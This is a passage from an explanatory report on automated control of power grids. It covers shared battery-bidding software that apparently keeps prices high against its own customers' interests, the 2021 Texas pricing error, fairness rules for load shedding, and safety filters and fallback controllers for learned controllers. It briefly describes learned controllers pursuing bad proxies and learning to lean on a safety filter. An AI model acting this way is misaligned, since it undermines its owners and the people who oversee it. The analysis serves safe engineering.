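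Whether this would happen in a real market is disputed. In the simulation, demand never changed and the same four plants competed in every round. At one round every five minutes, 100,000 rounds would take almost a year, during which a company learning by trial and error on a live market could lose a lot of money. During training, the part of each algorithm that judged its actions could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which studied markets more generally, relaxed an assumption of earlier work and found that high profits for every bidder were then difficult to reach. However, companies could train their bidders in simulators, and electricity markets have few sellers, who meet every day. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

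### Competitors with the same software

Evidence from Australia's National Electricity Market points to a simpler route to high prices, in which competitors buy their bidding software from the same company. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in that market. Owners set general goals and limits, such as how much risk to take, and the software submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which he could identify the software.

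Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids together. This could happen without collusion, since similar programs react similarly to the same news. Eschenbaum therefore recalculated the market's results with one battery offering more of its power at a lower price. In the evening peak, batteries passed up sales that would have made money for their owners when those sales would have lowered profits for competitors with the same software. Their bids were close to what they would have been if the software gave the same weight to those competitors' profits as to the owners'. The software therefore departed from its own customers' interests as well as the public's.

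The effect appeared only where one software product controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity near the market price. An authority that looked only at who owns the batteries would have seen independent competitors. Eschenbaum also formed 500 artificial groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. He estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year, which is small for a market of this size but could grow with the number of batteries. The estimate assumes that all other bids stay the same. He infers the software's behaviour from the bids and does not show what in the code produces it.

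In July 2025 the market began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. This made batteries respond better to scarcity, which makes the grid more efficient, but it also made batteries with the same software move together more closely.

Devices that act at the same time can strain a power grid even when nobody gains from it. Suppose 50,000 electric cars have 7 kW chargers that start when the price falls below a certain level. When it does, demand jumps by 350 MW within seconds, before the next dispatch run, even though each charger has done what its owner wanted. Great Britain requires home chargers to add a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes. The same cars would then add about 35 MW a minute, which power plants can follow much more easily.

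Large customers can also disconnect together. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power almost at once. The switching equipment was protecting each centre's computers, as the owners intended. The grid kept running, but its operators had far more power than they needed.

### How far the sceptics are right

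A sceptic could reply that most of this applies to game-playing agents and language models, not to the software that runs grids. A dispatch optimiser has a narrow job, anyone with access can read its formula, and operators will notice if it does something strange.

Much of this is true for conventional dispatch. The optimiser can change the output of power plants within fixed limits, but it can't alter its sensors or rewrite its own score. Theory also supports keeping it narrow. Constraints raise the minimum in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and smaller moves prevented the collapse in RAND's. Engineers can also calculate in advance how a new weight will change dispatch, as with the carbon price at which the two plants swap places. None of the studies above documents a learned controller harming a public grid by pursuing a bad proxy.

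The reply is weaker where the formula omits something, because people reading it see only what it includes. The five-minute rule in the outage index has been public for years. Operators also miss errors that look ordinary, as ERCOT did with some of its faulty prices. People may have no time to review a fast controller's actions, and may have no formula to read that would explain a learned controller's actions.

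An operator can read its own dispatch formula, but not the code that prepares the batteries' bids or the settings in 50,000 chargers, so reading the formula hardly helps it notice problems that arise from the combined actions of many owners. Even when officials notice that a formula is giving the wrong price, they can do further damage by correcting it by hand, as critics say happened in Texas during the winter storm of 2021.

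## The Texas pricing formula in the winter storm of 2021

In February 2021, the price of electricity in most of Texas dropped during the worst hours of a shortage, while millions of people had no power. The state's Public Utility Commission ordered a correction, and the grid operator, ERCOT, made it by typing a number into the pricing program. ERCOT left the number in place more than a day too long.

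The program followed a fixed formula and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant to AI because the conditions for public control were unusually good. A public body had set the formula's purpose, anyone could read the rules, and officials could change an input within hours. A learned system with the same gap would probably have been harder to diagnose.

### What the formula was for

A 1999 law made competition the normal way to set electricity prices in Texas. The Public Utility Commission outlined a scarcity-pricing formula in 2006 so that high prices when power was scarce would pay for rarely used plants. ERCOT added the detailed version in 2014 through a process open to companies and other interested parties. The Texas Court of Appeals explained in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* (2023) that high prices are meant to bring idle plants into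 service when demand threatens to exceed supply and to persuade large customers to use less.

In simplified form:

price = *P* + (*V* − *P*)·*r* + *E*, up to a cap

*P* is the price from ordinary supply and demand, *V* is the value of lost load, and *r* is the estimated chance that the remaining reserves will run out. If *P* is $50, *V* is $9,000 and *r* is 10%, the second term adds $895. Once reserves fall to a set minimum, the formula treats *r* as 100%, and the price reaches *V*.

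*E* corrects for some emergency measures by adding back the amount they take off the first two terms. For example, when ERCOT pays factories to switch off, demand falls and reserves look larger, so those terms can drop while the grid is still in trouble.

The commission set the cap at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, about 300 times a typical price of $30. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), the commission's rule simply set the value of lost load equal to the cap.

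### The night of 15 February

The storm reached Texas on the weekend of 13 and 14 February. In *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021) found that every type of power plant had failures, some from frozen equipment and others from lack of fuel. ERCOT had also underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW in its most extreme winter scenario. At its worst, the storm took out 48.6% of the generation available to ERCOT.

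At 1:20 a.m. on Monday 15 February, ERCOT declared its highest emergency level and began ordering load shedding. Plants kept failing faster than operators could cut demand, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to a low of 59.302. Below 59.4 hertz, operators had nine minutes before the whole grid was likely to fail. The frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and three seconds, while ERCOT ordered two more rounds of cuts totalling 6,500 MW. By 2:03 a.m. it was back at 60 hertz.

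ERCOT shed 10,500 MW that night and about 20,000 MW at the peak. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Operators had meant to rotate the outages so that nobody went without power for more than a few hours, but the cuts were too large to rotate without threatening power to hospitals and other critical sites. Many homes had no power for days in some of the coldest weather Texas had recorded.

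### Why the price fell

During the day, the price fell as low as about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed that the formula counted these reserves as if load shedding had ended.

King and colleagues trace the problem to the written rules. *E* covered some emergency measures but not forced load shedding. When ERCOT cut customers off, their demand disappeared from the calculation, although they wanted just as much electricity. The software did what the rules required, but the rules did not cover this case. The commission's chair, DeAnn Walker, nevertheless concluded that the mechanism had malfunctioned.

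The two-plant grid from the dispatch example shows the effect. The plants can produce 160 MW together, and the more expensive one costs $50 per megawatt-hour. Suppose customers want 170 MW, and operators cut off 20 MW of demand to cover the shortfall and keep 10 MW in reserve. For simplicity, the prices leave out the extra charge for low reserves.

| Situation | Demand in the formula | Available capacity | Price per MWh |
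|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 170 MW | 160 MW | $9,000 |
| After operators cut off 20 MW | 150 MW | 160 MW | $50 |
| Same cut, with the 20 MW added back | 170 MW | 160 MW | $9,000 |
| Everyone reconnected, real demand of 145 MW, 20 MW still added | 165 MW | 160 MW | $9,000 |

In the second row, the price is low, as if supply were comfortable, because some customers have no power. The price in Texas did not fall this far, probably because reserves were still low enough to add a large charge.

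An error in the pricing algorithm can't have caused the first blackouts, because it arose only after load shedding had begun. At most, the low price made the shortage last longer. Court staff nevertheless wrote, in a summary of the Supreme Court of Texas' decision in *Pub. Util. Comm'n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, that the error was partly to blame for the failure to produce enough power.

### A correction by hand

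The commission met on the evening of 15 February and ordered ERCOT to make prices account for the customers who had been cut off. It reasoned that scarcity is at its maximum during load shedding, so the price should be too. The commission also ordered ERCOT to raise the prices it had already set that day, but dropped this part of the order a day later, as S&P Global's *Texas regulators keep prices near $9,000/MWh cap during rotating outages* (2021) reported. Commissioner Arthur D'Andrea said the commission should not reprice if it would harm people who were not at fault.

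The pricing program had no input for forced load shedding, so ERCOT used the input that normally records blocks of demand moved between grids. London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) reconstructs what happened from ERCOT's published data. At 10:15 p.m. on 15 February, that input jumped from zero to 19,000 MW, the amount of load then being shed. The added demand pushed the program's total above the available supply, and the price went to $9,000.

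For two days, the figure roughly followed the amount of load shedding. On the evening of 17 February, ERCOT fixed it at 20,000 MW. The last load shedding ended at 11:55 that night, but the figure stayed at 20,000 MW until 9 a.m. on 19 February. In between, the grid had spare capacity while the price indicated a severe shortage, as in the last row of the table.

The commission's orders also suspended a consumer protection that would have raised the price cap instead of lowering it. If a typical backup plant would have earned more than $315,000 per megawatt in a year, the rules changed the cap to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was higher. Gas normally costs less than $10 per million British thermal units, so 50 times its price is normally less than $500. On 16 February, gas in Houston cost $180.66, which would have put the cap at $9,033. King and colleagues calculate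 that the cap would have reached $15,359 on 18 February and added about $5.2 billion to the week's energy costs, assuming that ERCOT still held prices at the cap. Suspending the rule was therefore probably a good decision, though officials had to make it during an emergency.

### What the extra hours cost

Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the commission, found that ERCOT had kept the price at its maximum for about 32 hours after load shedding ended, contrary to the commission's order. Potomac Economics (2021) calculated that this overpriced energy by $16 billion. The company's *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022) gives the total value of electricity from 13 to 19 February as $59 billion.

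Consumers did not pay an extra $16 billion, because many utilities owned power plants or had agreed prices in advance. After setting each company's gains against its losses, the monitor estimated that correcting the extra hours would move about $4.2 billion between companies. It also wanted to correct the prices of some reserves, which had risen above $25,000 per megawatt, because it argued that holding power ready to prevent a shortage should not cost more than the shortage itself. That correction would move another $900 million.

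The commission refused to recalculate the prices for the extra hours. Watson (2021) reported that D'Andrea, by then its chairman, said people had acted on those prices and would have acted differently on others. Repricing could bankrupt a city or a cooperative that had protected itself through other contracts, even if it seemed to protect consumers. The objection was serious and grew stronger each day, because traders were settling other contracts at the same prices.

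By May, companies owed ERCOT almost $3 billion for electricity and related services during the storm. Brazos Electric, a bankrupt cooperative, owed more than half of this. ERCOT's normal procedure for spreading such losses across the market would have taken 96 years.

### Two court rulings

Luminant, a power company that both buys and sells electricity, said it had lost a net $1 billion by buying at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. It challenged the commission's orders in court.

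In March 2023, the Texas Court of Appeals ruled for Luminant. The 1999 law tells regulators to use competition "to the greatest extent feasible" and to interfere with it as little as possible. The judges noted that for four days the minimum price had been the same as the maximum, which eliminated competition. They accepted that the storm might have justified extraordinary changes to the formula, but held that the commission had no power to impose a single price.

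The Supreme Court of Texas reversed this ruling in 2024. It noted that the law also requires a reliable grid and gives the commission "complete authority" over ERCOT. The law's wording shows that competition sometimes has to give way, and the court held that the commission should decide when, because it has expertise that judges lack. The court also found that the commission had followed the rules for emergencies closely enough by explaining the danger and posting its orders online, even though it had not filed them for official publication.

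The two rulings show how a stated goal can leave the most important choice open. The legislature wanted both competitive prices and a reliable supply, but the law did not specify exactly how to choose between them when half the power plants failed, so three commissioners had to decide in an evening.

### Whether $9,000 brought more power

The Supreme Court declined to say whether the higher price or the earlier load shedding had saved the grid. On the first night it was the load shedding, since the frequency had recovered about 20 hours before ERCOT entered the first correction. It is still uncertain whether the higher price shortened the blackouts.

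The best argument that the $9,000 price helped is that a plant owner buying gas at the Houston price on 16 February would have lost money selling electricity at $1,200 per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units for each megawatt-hour, and that much gas would have cost about $1,265. Large factories that could choose when to run also had more reason to stay off at $9,000.

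However, a high price can't get a plant running if it is frozen or has no gas. D'Andrea, who had supported the orders, said in March that the state's problem was "more physical than market-based". Prices had already reached the cap at times in the days before the blackouts, so owners had strong reasons to run whatever plants they could. ERCOT could also have ordered particular plants to run and guaranteed their costs, which would have covered expensive gas without raising the price for every buyer.

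London Economics estimates that without the orders, the price would have averaged $2,404 instead of $8,982 from the evening of 15 February to the morning of 19 February. It did the study for Vistra, Luminant's parent company, which expected to lose about $2 billion from the storm. The estimate doesn't show how many plants would have shut down at the lower price. Load shedding shrank on 17 February while the price was at $9,000, but forecasters expected the average temperature that day to rise from about −10°C to −3°C, which would have reduced demand and helped plants restart.

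The higher price may have kept some gas plants running on 16 and 17 February, but there is no good estimate of how many. The evidence is much clearer for the last 32 hours. Potomac Economics found that more plants were online than the grid needed, and that they had offered power well below $9,000. ERCOT then owed generators about $1 billion for profits they had missed because it didn't need more of their power. ERCOT's best defence is that it still considered the grid at risk and wanted plants to stay ready, but the commission's order covered only the period of load shedding.

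### Gas facilities missing from the protected lists

Some of the blackouts also made the fuel shortage worse. Many gas wells, processing plants and pipelines run on electricity. Utilities keep lists of critical customers whose power they try not to cut, but some gas companies had never told their utilities that their sites were critical. When utilities cut power to these sites, less gas reached the power plants, which then produced less electricity.

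The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation jointly reported in November 2021 that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed were not protected from load shedding. King and colleagues also found 67 electricity meters at sites that supplied fuel to power plants but had joined an ERCOT programme that paid them to switch off in an emergency. At least five of these sites later told their utility that they were critical.

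Frozen equipment had cut gas supplies to some power plants days before the blackouts, so the lists did not start the crisis. But the operators who followed the lists could not tell that a site was missing, just as the repair software in the storm-hit town would leave out a frail resident who had never registered.

### What Texas changed

All three commissioners resigned after the storm. The legislature passed laws on preparing for winter emergencies and on identifying critical gas facilities. ERCOT changed its pricing rules so that the formula counts forced load shedding. A 2023 law also limits how the commission can instruct ERCOT. The commission normally has to use a formal case, a rule or a written order approved by a majority, and it may give spoken instructions only in urgent situations and under a procedure set in advance.

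The lower price cap, now $5,000 per megawatt-hour, also reduces what an error like the one in 2021 could cost.

Texas also no longer uses the price cap as its only estimate of the harm from a blackout. A 2024 customer survey for ERCOT estimated the value of lost load at roughly $35,000 per megawatt-hour, about seven times the highest price a generator can normally receive. The commission adopted this figure for planning, where it can justify spending more to prevent blackouts without exposing customers to prices that high. Respondents answered individually, without the briefings and discussions of the 1990s polls.

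## Deciding who loses power in a shortage

A single value of lost load, such as the $35,000 from the Texas survey, can't help operators choose whose power to cut, because it treats every customer's loss as equally bad. Software that uses a different value for each customer can make that choice, but only by ranking the customers.

### How operators choose now

In a shortage, the regional grid operator usually tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, often in proportion to the utility's share of peak demand. The utility then switches off feeders, the local lines that each carry power from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. It rotates the outages so that each group loses power for an hour or a few hours, and it skips feeders that serve hospitals, waterworks and other critical sites. Great Britain's emergency plan sorts customers into lettered blocks that would each lose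 power for three hours at a time. South African utilities published similar timetables during the country's long shortages. If the grid's frequency falls too fast for people to respond, relays disconnect feeders that engineers chose in advance.

Taking turns works well while the shortage is small. Suppose a utility has 100 feeders of equal size and protects 40 of them. To cut a fifth of demand, it has to keep 20 of the other 60 off at any time, so each is off for eight hours a day. To cut half of demand, it has to keep 50 off, so each is off for 20 hours a day. Texas utilities had this problem in 2021. Protecting more feeders makes the outages longer for everyone else.

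The list also protects whole feeders, so a household on the same feeder as a hospital keeps its power even if nobody there is frail, while someone who uses a ventilator at home two streets away may lose theirs. Texas and California let such patients register with their utility, but registering doesn't guarantee them power in a blackout.

In dry, windy weather, some utilities also switch off lines that could start a fire. One such shutoff by Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, left more than 900,000 homes and businesses without power in October 2019. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, explain that utilities typically switch off every line whose fire risk is above a set threshold. Because this rule considers each line separately, the same communities can lose power repeatedly in one fire season. Yet a utility may have many combinations of lines to choose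 from that would reduce the fire risk by about the same amount but cut off different communities.

*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites an analysis in which highly vulnerable counties had about twice as many outages lasting at least an hour as less vulnerable counties, and about three times as many lasting at least eight hours. Storm damage and slow repairs can also cause such differences, so these figures don't show that operators single out vulnerable places for load shedding.

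### The cheapest cut

Suppose supply is 10 MW short, and two invented districts, Hilltop and Dockside, each use 50 MW. The software values a lost megawatt-hour at $20,000 in Hilltop and $5,000 in Dockside. If *h* and *d* are the megawatts it cuts from each, the problem is:

Choose *h* and *d* to minimise 20,000·*h* + 5,000·*d*

subject to *h* + *d* = 10, with *h* and *d* each between 0 and 50

The optimiser cuts all 10 MW from Dockside, which loses 20% of its power, and nothing from Hilltop. This loss is valued at $50,000 an hour, compared with $125,000 if each district lost 5 MW. Dockside would still bear the whole cut if its power were valued at $19,999 per MWh, just below Hilltop's $20,000. It would also bear the whole cut in the next shortage.

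This result arises partly because the formula gives the tenth hour without power no more weight than the first. But later hours often do more harm, because food spoils and batteries run down. If harm grew with the square of the hours, ten hours in one district would count as 100, while five hours in each of two similar districts would count as 50 in total. Sharing the outage would then be more equal and do less total harm.

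### Where the values come from

One way to estimate the loss from a power cut is to divide an area's economic output by its electricity use. A district with a steady demand of 50 MW uses 438,000 MWh a year. If it produces goods and services worth $8.76 billion a year, the estimate is $20,000 per megawatt-hour. If it produces $2.19 billion, the estimate is $5,000. This method works best for businesses that can't operate without power. It overstates the loss if they can catch up later, and understates it if a brief cut ruins a whole batch. Homes have no measured output, so some studies value an hour of interrupted leisure at a fraction of the wage, which makes the same outage count for less in a low-wage household.

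In surveys, people usually name a higher figure for the compensation they would accept for an outage than for what they would pay to avoid one. Suppose two households would each pay 1% of their monthly income to avoid losing 4 kilowatt-hours in an evening outage. The household with $8,000 a month would pay $80, or $20,000 per megawatt-hour, and the one with $2,000 would pay $20, or $5,000 per megawatt-hour. An optimiser using these values would give the richer household's evening four times the weight, even though both would give up the same share of their income. Economists can also look at what people spend on backup generators, but that depends on income too.

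Analysts could correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar from a poorer household. If the average income is $5,000 and they multiply each household's figure by the average income divided by that household's income, both districts' values become $12,500. Every way of dividing the 10 MW then costs $125,000 an hour, so minimising cost no longer favours either district. This correction would be a mistake if Hilltop's value were high because it has a glassworks whose furnaces crack when they cool. Officials therefore need to know why a value is high before they use it.

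In *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025) model fire-weather shutoffs and allow a separate value of lost load for each location. A utility using such a model would have to decide whether those values should differ.

### Rival definitions of a fair cut

Let *r* be the share of a district's demand that the operator cuts. A fair cut could then mean any of the following:

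- Equal shares: *r*₁ = *r*₂ = … = *r*ₙ.
- Smallest worst case: choose the cuts that make the largest *r* as small as possible.
- Limited inequality: ΣᵢΣⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*(*n* − 1)·*r̄*) ≤ *β*, where *r̄* is the average of the *r*s and *β* is the limit.
- Equal hours over a year: make the largest *H* + *t* as small as possible, where *H* is the average number of hours a district's customers have already lost this year and *t* is what the new cut adds.
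- Priority to the vulnerable: make the largest *v*·*r* as small as possible, where *v* is higher in districts with more medically or socially vulnerable people.

The formula for limited inequality is a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) adapted it to power cuts in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*. Their version is 0 when every district loses the same share and 1 when one district bears the whole cut.

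Suppose the Gini limit is 0.5, Dockside's vulnerability score is three times Hilltop's, and Dockside's customers have already gone without power for six hours this year, compared with two for Hilltop's.

| Rule | Cut in Hilltop | Cut in Dockside | Valued loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest valued loss | 0 | 10 MW | $50,000 |
| Gini coefficient of at most 0.5, then lowest valued loss | 2.5 MW | 7.5 MW | $87,500 |
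| Equal shares or smallest worst case | 5 MW | 5 MW | $125,000 |
| Priority to the vulnerable | 7.5 MW | 2.5 MW | $162,500 |
| Equal hours over a year | 10 MW | 0 | $200,000 |

Equal shares and equal hours could both be called fair, but equal hours would put the whole cut on Hilltop for 20 hours of such shortages, until its customers had also lost six hours on average. The costs in the last column depend on the disputed money values. With the income-adjusted value of $12,500 in both districts, the cost in every row would be $125,000, and fairness would appear to add no cost.

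Cutting equal shares and minimizing the worst case can also conflict. If critical sites used all but 2 MW of Hilltop's power, no plan could cut equal shares, spare those sites and still cover the shortage. The worst-case rule would cut 2 MW from Hilltop and 8 MW from Dockside.

*Fairly Wired* (2025) uses a rule called leximin, which is stricter than protecting only the worst-off household. It first gives the worst-off household as much connected time as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Suppose three households need 2 kilowatts each, but only 4 kilowatts are available, and the second household's line runs through the first's. The second and third households take turns, while the first is always connected. The first household gets twice as much time as each of the others only because of its place on the line, but disconnecting it wouldn't give the others any more time.

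Each household in this model is either on or off, which makes the calculation hard. *Fairly Wired* proves that even deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. For networks that branch like a tree, as many local grids do, it also gives a fast method that gets as close to the best answer as required.

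### What fairness has cost in simulations

No utility appears to choose whose power to cut with an optimiser that includes one of these fairness formulas. Rotating outages come closest to equal hours, but they follow a timetable and don't adjust for outages people have already had from storms or faults. The evidence on cost comes from simulations, including those in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2024), *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2024) and *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026).

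| Study | Simulated situation | Fairness rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 14-point grid that loses its largest generator | Gini limit tightened from 1 to 0.05 | Total cost up 1.27%, with 1.03 MW more cut |
| Sundar and colleagues | 14-point grid, 9,765 combinations of damaged lines | Nearly equal cuts in megawatts | Efficiency down by up to about 4% |
| Kody and colleagues | 73-point grid, ten days of fire weather | Higher penalty for cutting places that have already lost power | Unserved demand up from 13.7% to 14.7% |
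| Kody and colleagues | The same | Smallest gap between the most-cut and least-cut places | Unserved demand up from 13.7% to 43.7% |
| Pollack and colleagues | Synthetic Texas grid, five days of fire weather, $1 billion to bury lines | Smallest worst case across population groups | Unserved demand up from 0.33% to between 0.41% and 0.53% |
| Mao and colleagues | 33-point grid, 24 hours of repairs after a disaster | Several rules for equal service | Restoration cost up 52% to 88%, or 8.64% under a cost limit |

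Spreading the cuts costs little in Fang and colleagues' study because they assume a lost megawatt-hour is worth $500,000 everywhere, so the main added cost is the extra power lost in the wires. It would cost far more if values differed as much as Hilltop's and Dockside's. Even with equal values, an optimiser can concentrate the cuts in one place. With no effective Gini limit, one point on the grid lost almost all its power while most others lost none, because of the network's layout. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) describes the same problem on local grids, where maximising total welfare disadvantages customers at some locations.

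Power cuts often cannot be shared exactly equally. Sundar and colleagues found no plan that did so in 9,131 of their 9,765 cases. They compared cuts in megawatts rather than as a percentage of each customer's demand. Equal cuts in megawatts are especially hard on small customers, because a cut that a factory would barely notice may exceed a small customer's whole demand.

The worst result in the table, 43.7%, shows how a fairness rule can become a bad proxy. Kody and colleagues suspect that the optimiser narrowed the gap by cutting power to places that could have kept it, which did not help the worst-hit places. The rule with the growing penalty avoided this problem because an unnecessary cut could only worsen its score. It spread the cuts more evenly, with one percentage point more unserved demand and almost the same fire risk.

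The much higher costs in Mao and colleagues' study come largely from the order of repairs. In the cheapest plan, one isolated area had no power for 17 hours. Under the worst-case rule, crews repaired that area's supply line earlier, which cut the outage to 10 hours but raised the cost by 52%. Once an area is connected, operators can share power more cheaply. In two of the plans, crews repaired the lines in the same order, but the operator divided the available power differently. These results are about recovery from damage, so they don't directly predict the cost of sharing power during a supply shortage.

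Mao and colleagues also varied a parameter, *α*, that controls how strongly the plan favours the worst-served places. The extra cost was 54% at *α* = 1 and 88% at *α* = 2, but only 52% under the pure worst-case rule. The fairness formula uses the percentage of demand served at each place, while cost depends on the amount of energy, so the extra cost depends on which places are large. A public body therefore can't assume that cost rises steadily as the plan becomes fairer.

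Some recent research on managing power grids in fire weather leaves out fairness. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (2026) minimises the combined cost of buying power, leaving demand unserved and switching lines. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a learned controller for shutoffs in fire weather. If its reward counted only costs like these, the controller could learn to keep cutting power in the same places, where doing so costs least.

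### Who counts as vulnerable

Giving priority to vulnerable people requires data about them, and the usual data can mislead. Pollack and colleagues tested rules modelled on Justice40, a US policy that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. President Trump revoked the order behind the policy in January 2025. In their simulation, a utility had $1 billion to bury power lines so that it could shut off fewer of them in fire weather. The rules required it to direct 40% of either the money or the reduction in power cuts to census tracts that an official index labelled vulnerable.

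With no such rule, Indigenous Texans lost 0.97% of their power, almost three times the average. Three of the four versions of the rule raised this to between 1.07% and 1.41%, and the fourth lowered it only to 0.88%. Overall power cuts rose under all four. Indigenous people made up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where their share was highest, so the averages for those tracts did not reflect their situation. Under the rules, more money also probably went to places where burying lines was expensive, leaving less for other lines.

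Minimizing the worst-hit group's cut worked better. It reduced the Indigenous figure to between 0.75% and 0.79%, although every other racial group lost more power than under the plan with no rule. However, this method needs data on race, and Pollack and colleagues warn that using race explicitly may be illegal in some states, citing California's Proposition 209 as an example. Income data might avoid that problem, but in their simulation low-income Texans had no more than the average share of cuts, so a rule based on income would have missed the people who were worst off.

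A vulnerability score can also do harm if it is in the wrong part of the formula. Greenough and colleagues apply theirs to the damage a fire would do, not to the outages, so the software is more likely to switch off lines that run through vulnerable communities. Switching them off protects those communities from fire but could leave them without power more often.

Medical need seems a better basis for priority than a neighbourhood average, because losing power can harm patients directly. But registers of these patients are incomplete, and a utility that cuts off a feeder cuts off every house on it. Smart meters with remote switches could in principle keep a patient's house on, but utilities would have to switch many thousands of meters quickly and reliably in an emergency. Until they can, giving each patient a battery may protect them better than any change to the priority formula.

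### What a public could decide

A deliberating public could decide whether to consider income when choosing whose power goes off, and whether fairness should apply to a single shortage or a whole year. Kody and colleagues' rule gives outages less weight as they age, so one from ten days before the latest counts only about a third as much. Engineers have no technical reason to prefer this to a yearly total, but people who have lost power three times in a summer may have a strong preference.

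The balance between fire and blackouts is another public choice. Kody and colleagues' basic formula is:

Choose which lines to switch off to minimise *a*·(share of demand unserved) + (1 − *a*)·(share of fire risk remaining)

They set *a* between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the day's fire danger, because this range produced moderate load shedding in their test. On a real grid, this weight would determine how many people lose power to make a destructive fire less likely. Residents of the fire zone and customers elsewhere on the same lines may disagree about it, so a panel should include both.

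Engineers have to work out which feeders they can switch, how fast, and what each rule would do on the actual network. They should also test whether a rule ever cuts more power than necessary. The protected list needs judgement from both the engineers and the panel. A panel can say that dialysis clinics matter more than shopping centres, but it first needs to know how many extra hours without power each addition would impose on everyone else. Engineers could offer the panel a choice of plans, as with the carbon limit, instead of asking it for a value of *β* or *α*. One plan might leave the worst-hit area without power for 17 hours, and another might cost 52% more and reduce this to 10.

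An emergency may leave only seconds to calculate the cuts. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, designed a neural network to help calculate fair cuts within milliseconds. Their formula limits how far any area's cut can exceed the average, how much two areas' cuts can differ, and how heavily cuts can fall on areas with traits such as low income. The network predicts which limits will affect the answer, and a short calculation then uses only those limits to find the cuts. If the network misses one of these limits, the plan may overload a line or break the fairness rule that the panel chose, so the operator needs a way to check the plan first.

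## Testing and limiting an AI system that controls physical plant

Checking a load-shedding plan can mean testing whether the controller stays within safe limits or whether it pursues the right aim. A plan that takes all 10 MW from Dockside in every shortage would pass most engineering tests because it overloads no line and damages no equipment, but a panel might reject it as unfair.

Most engineering assurance checks only whether a system stays within its limits. It can cover an aim if people have turned that aim into a limit. For example, engineers can test a rule that a nursing home must have power within four hours just as they test a line's capacity. This kind of testing doesn't cover aims that appear in the formula only as weights or that nobody included.

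### Correcting an unsafe command

Engineers can put a filter between a learned controller and the plant. It passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the calculation as:

Choose *u* to minimise ½·‖*u* − *v*‖²

subject to *s*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0

Here *v* is the command the controller proposed, *u* is the command that reaches the plant, *x* is the plant's current state and *s* stands for the safety limits.

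In the two-plant grid, demand is 100 MW and the line from plant A can carry at most 70 MW. If the controller sets A to 78 MW and B to 22 MW, the filter changes these to 70 and 30. If there were a third plant, C, the filter would add 4 MW each at B and C to replace the missing 8 MW, because that is the smallest overall change, even if C polluted far more than B. Engineers can change how the filter measures distance, but somebody first has to notice that this measure ignores the public's priorities.

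The method assumes that someone can write down which commands are safe, that at least one exists, and that the safe commands form a convex set, which has no gaps. A plant that must either be off or produce at least 40 MW violates the last assumption. A request for 20 MW is equally close to 0 and 40, so there is no single nearest safe command. Markgraf and colleagues also count a command as safe only if some series of later commands can keep the system within its limits from then on. Emptying a battery at 5 p.m., for example, might overload nothing but leave the operator short of power at 7.

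*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a filter that looks only one step ahead. On a simulated 14-point grid, the filter blocked any action it predicted would load a line above 98% of its limit, and did nothing instead. After a forced line outage, a learned agent lasted an average of about 50 of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it. But the filtered agent's peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit, although the paper presents the limits as hard guarantees. This is probably because a line can overload after an outage if the agent does nothing. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, so its figures deserve little weight, but it illustrates the real difficulty that sometimes no safe command exists.

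Finding the nearest safe command can also take too long when a system has many settings. *FAITH* (2026) therefore trains one neural network to judge which commands are safe and another to make the correction. The safety condition then holds only "up to learning errors", and engineers have more networks to check.

A filter also affects what the controller learns. If the filter reduces requests for 72, 76 and 80 MW from plant A to 70 MW, all three earn the same reward, so training gives the controller no reason to stop requesting 80. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. Without this penalty, a controller might pass every test and still depend entirely on the filter.

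### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also let the learned controller act freely until the plant nears a limit, at which point a monitor switches control to a fallback controller. This arrangement is called a Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems were running.

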